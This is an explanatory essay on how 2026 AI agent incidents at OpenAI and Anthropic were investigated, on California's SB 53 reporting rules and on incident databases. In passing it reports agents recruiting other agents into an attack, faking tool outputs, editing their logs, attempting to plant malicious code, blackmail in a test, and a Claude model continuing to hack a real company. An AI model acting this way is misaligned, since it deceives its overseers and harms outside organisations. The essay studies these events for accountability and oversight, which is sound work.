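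METR took no payment for its investigation, which had strict limits. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices, at first for two days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact information, though METR stated that the report noted every redaction important to the conclusions.

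The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. These limits affected who appeared to be at fault. The investigators could describe in detail how an agent persuaded others to join the attack, but their brief did not cover whether managers should have resumed the tests on 7 July. Most sentences in METR's summary have "agents" as their subject partly because OpenAI agreed to questions about agents.

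The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyse it. Greenblatt said its analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team noticed no specific case of Sol lying but was not confident that it would have caught one. Human investigators could have checked a sample of the transcripts more thoroughly, though a sample might have missed the few agents that organised the rest.

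METR published proposals for independent investigations on 28 July, a month before its report on OpenAI. It wanted investigators to find out whether a model had tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would also check whether the developer's planned remedies addressed the cause. The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this.

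| METR's proposal | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Earlier incidents in training outside the scope |
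| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also suggested ablation tests, which retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. These tests would provide much better evidence of the developer's role than transcripts can, but they would be expensive, and only the developer is likely to have the necessary data and computers.

Anthropic offered better terms in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public. Anthropic had kept the right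 to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August risk report, though it did not use that right or redact anything.

But freedom to publish a conclusion is worth less without the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from other developers. This may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, had already argued against this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because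 other accountants would check them in much the same way, but AI evaluators have not yet agreed on comparable checks.

In November OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that these fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. For example, OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

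The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR says it accepts no money from the companies it evaluates or their employees, but those companies give it free use of their models. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that several METR staff used to work for them. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Such ties are hard to avoid while most people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them. A developer's power to refuse the next visit may threaten METR's independence more than these ties do, because it could make any evaluator cautious.

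A government can investigate a company without being invited. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena to OpenAI that defined its terms to make the requests "as broad as possible". OpenAI can challenge a subpoena in court, but it cannot narrow one to the agents' behaviour on its own. However, a state attorney general may lack the expertise to run a resampling experiment, and a company facing a possible lawsuit has reason to disclose no more than it must.

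The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American aviation accidents, can demand evidence. Manufacturers contribute technical help, but the Board controls the findings. It determines the probable cause of an accident without assigning liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue using other evidence. A similar board for AI could let developers' staff speak more freely without letting the developers choose the questions.

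### When California requires a report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One such incident is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts only deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". An analysis by the California State Assembly contains the same exclusion.

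The exclusion makes sense for ordinary red teaming. If a tester tells a model to switch off a monitor and lie about it, and the model does, the test has worked as intended. Without the exclusion, the developer might have to report such tests, and the state would find it harder to spot the dangerous cases among them.

The exclusion does not cover everything that happens during a test. "This behavior" refers to the deception, so a test of hacking skill is not obviously "designed to elicit" a model's attempts to fool its developer. OpenAI's agents, for example, faked tool outputs and tried to edit their action logs. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than the company. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the deception would still have to demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than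 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The other three kinds of incident have no exclusion for evaluations, but they are even harder to meet because each requires actual harm. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The other two are loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights, and both count only if somebody is hurt. No public account suggests that the 2026 break-ins injured anyone or came close to $1 billion in damage. The law also covers deception of the developer but not of strangers, so the programmers Mythos 5 invented would not have counted as deception under it.

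Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public may never see the report, because the law exempts it from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation. An outside contractor that told the state about a dangerous test could therefore lose the developer as a customer.

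### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, defines an "incident" as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. It classifies harm that has not yet occurred or been detected as an "issue". Under these definitions, the attack on Hugging Face is an incident, while blackmail of a fictional engineer is at most an issue.

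The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates incidents, which cause harm, from "hazards", which could plausibly lead to it. Its definition of an incident includes harm from a system's development as well as its use, so it can cover tests. The AI Incident Database also counts near harms as incidents. For example, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project, but a maintainer refused it. The OECD would call that attempt a hazard, as long as it caused no actual harm, so totals from the two sources are not directly comparable.

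The AI Incident Database summarises each case by naming the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and those harmed. This is better than a headline that names only the model, but a contractor such as Irregular does not fit either role well, and the summary has no standard place for the instructions the model was given. The database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on news reports, which the OECD's monitor processes automatically. If a report wrongly describes a model as having "escaped", that error can end up in the data that researchers later count.

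METR keeps a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades each agent on how far it knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits and on what it did to hide this. These grades are useful measures of the agent's conduct, but neither would distinguish an agent that ignored an easy, legitimate solution from one that had an impossible task and no way to quit. A third grade for the test designer's part in the incident would help.

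### Rewriting a headline

CyberScoop's headline on the Claude incidents was "Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests". "Accidentally" is a good description of the open network but not of the break-ins. Anthropic had told the models to break into something, and Opus 4.7 carried on in four runs after recognising that its target was a real company. A headline of about the same length could be "Claude hacked three organisations after testers wrongly told it that it was offline". That identifies the testers' mistake without excusing the model, but it leaves out the safeguards and the frequency. Those fit in the first sentence of the article:

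In six of the 141,006 cybersecurity test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, all running without the filters on Anthropic's released models. Anthropic had told them to attack a fictional target and had wrongly said that they had no internet access.
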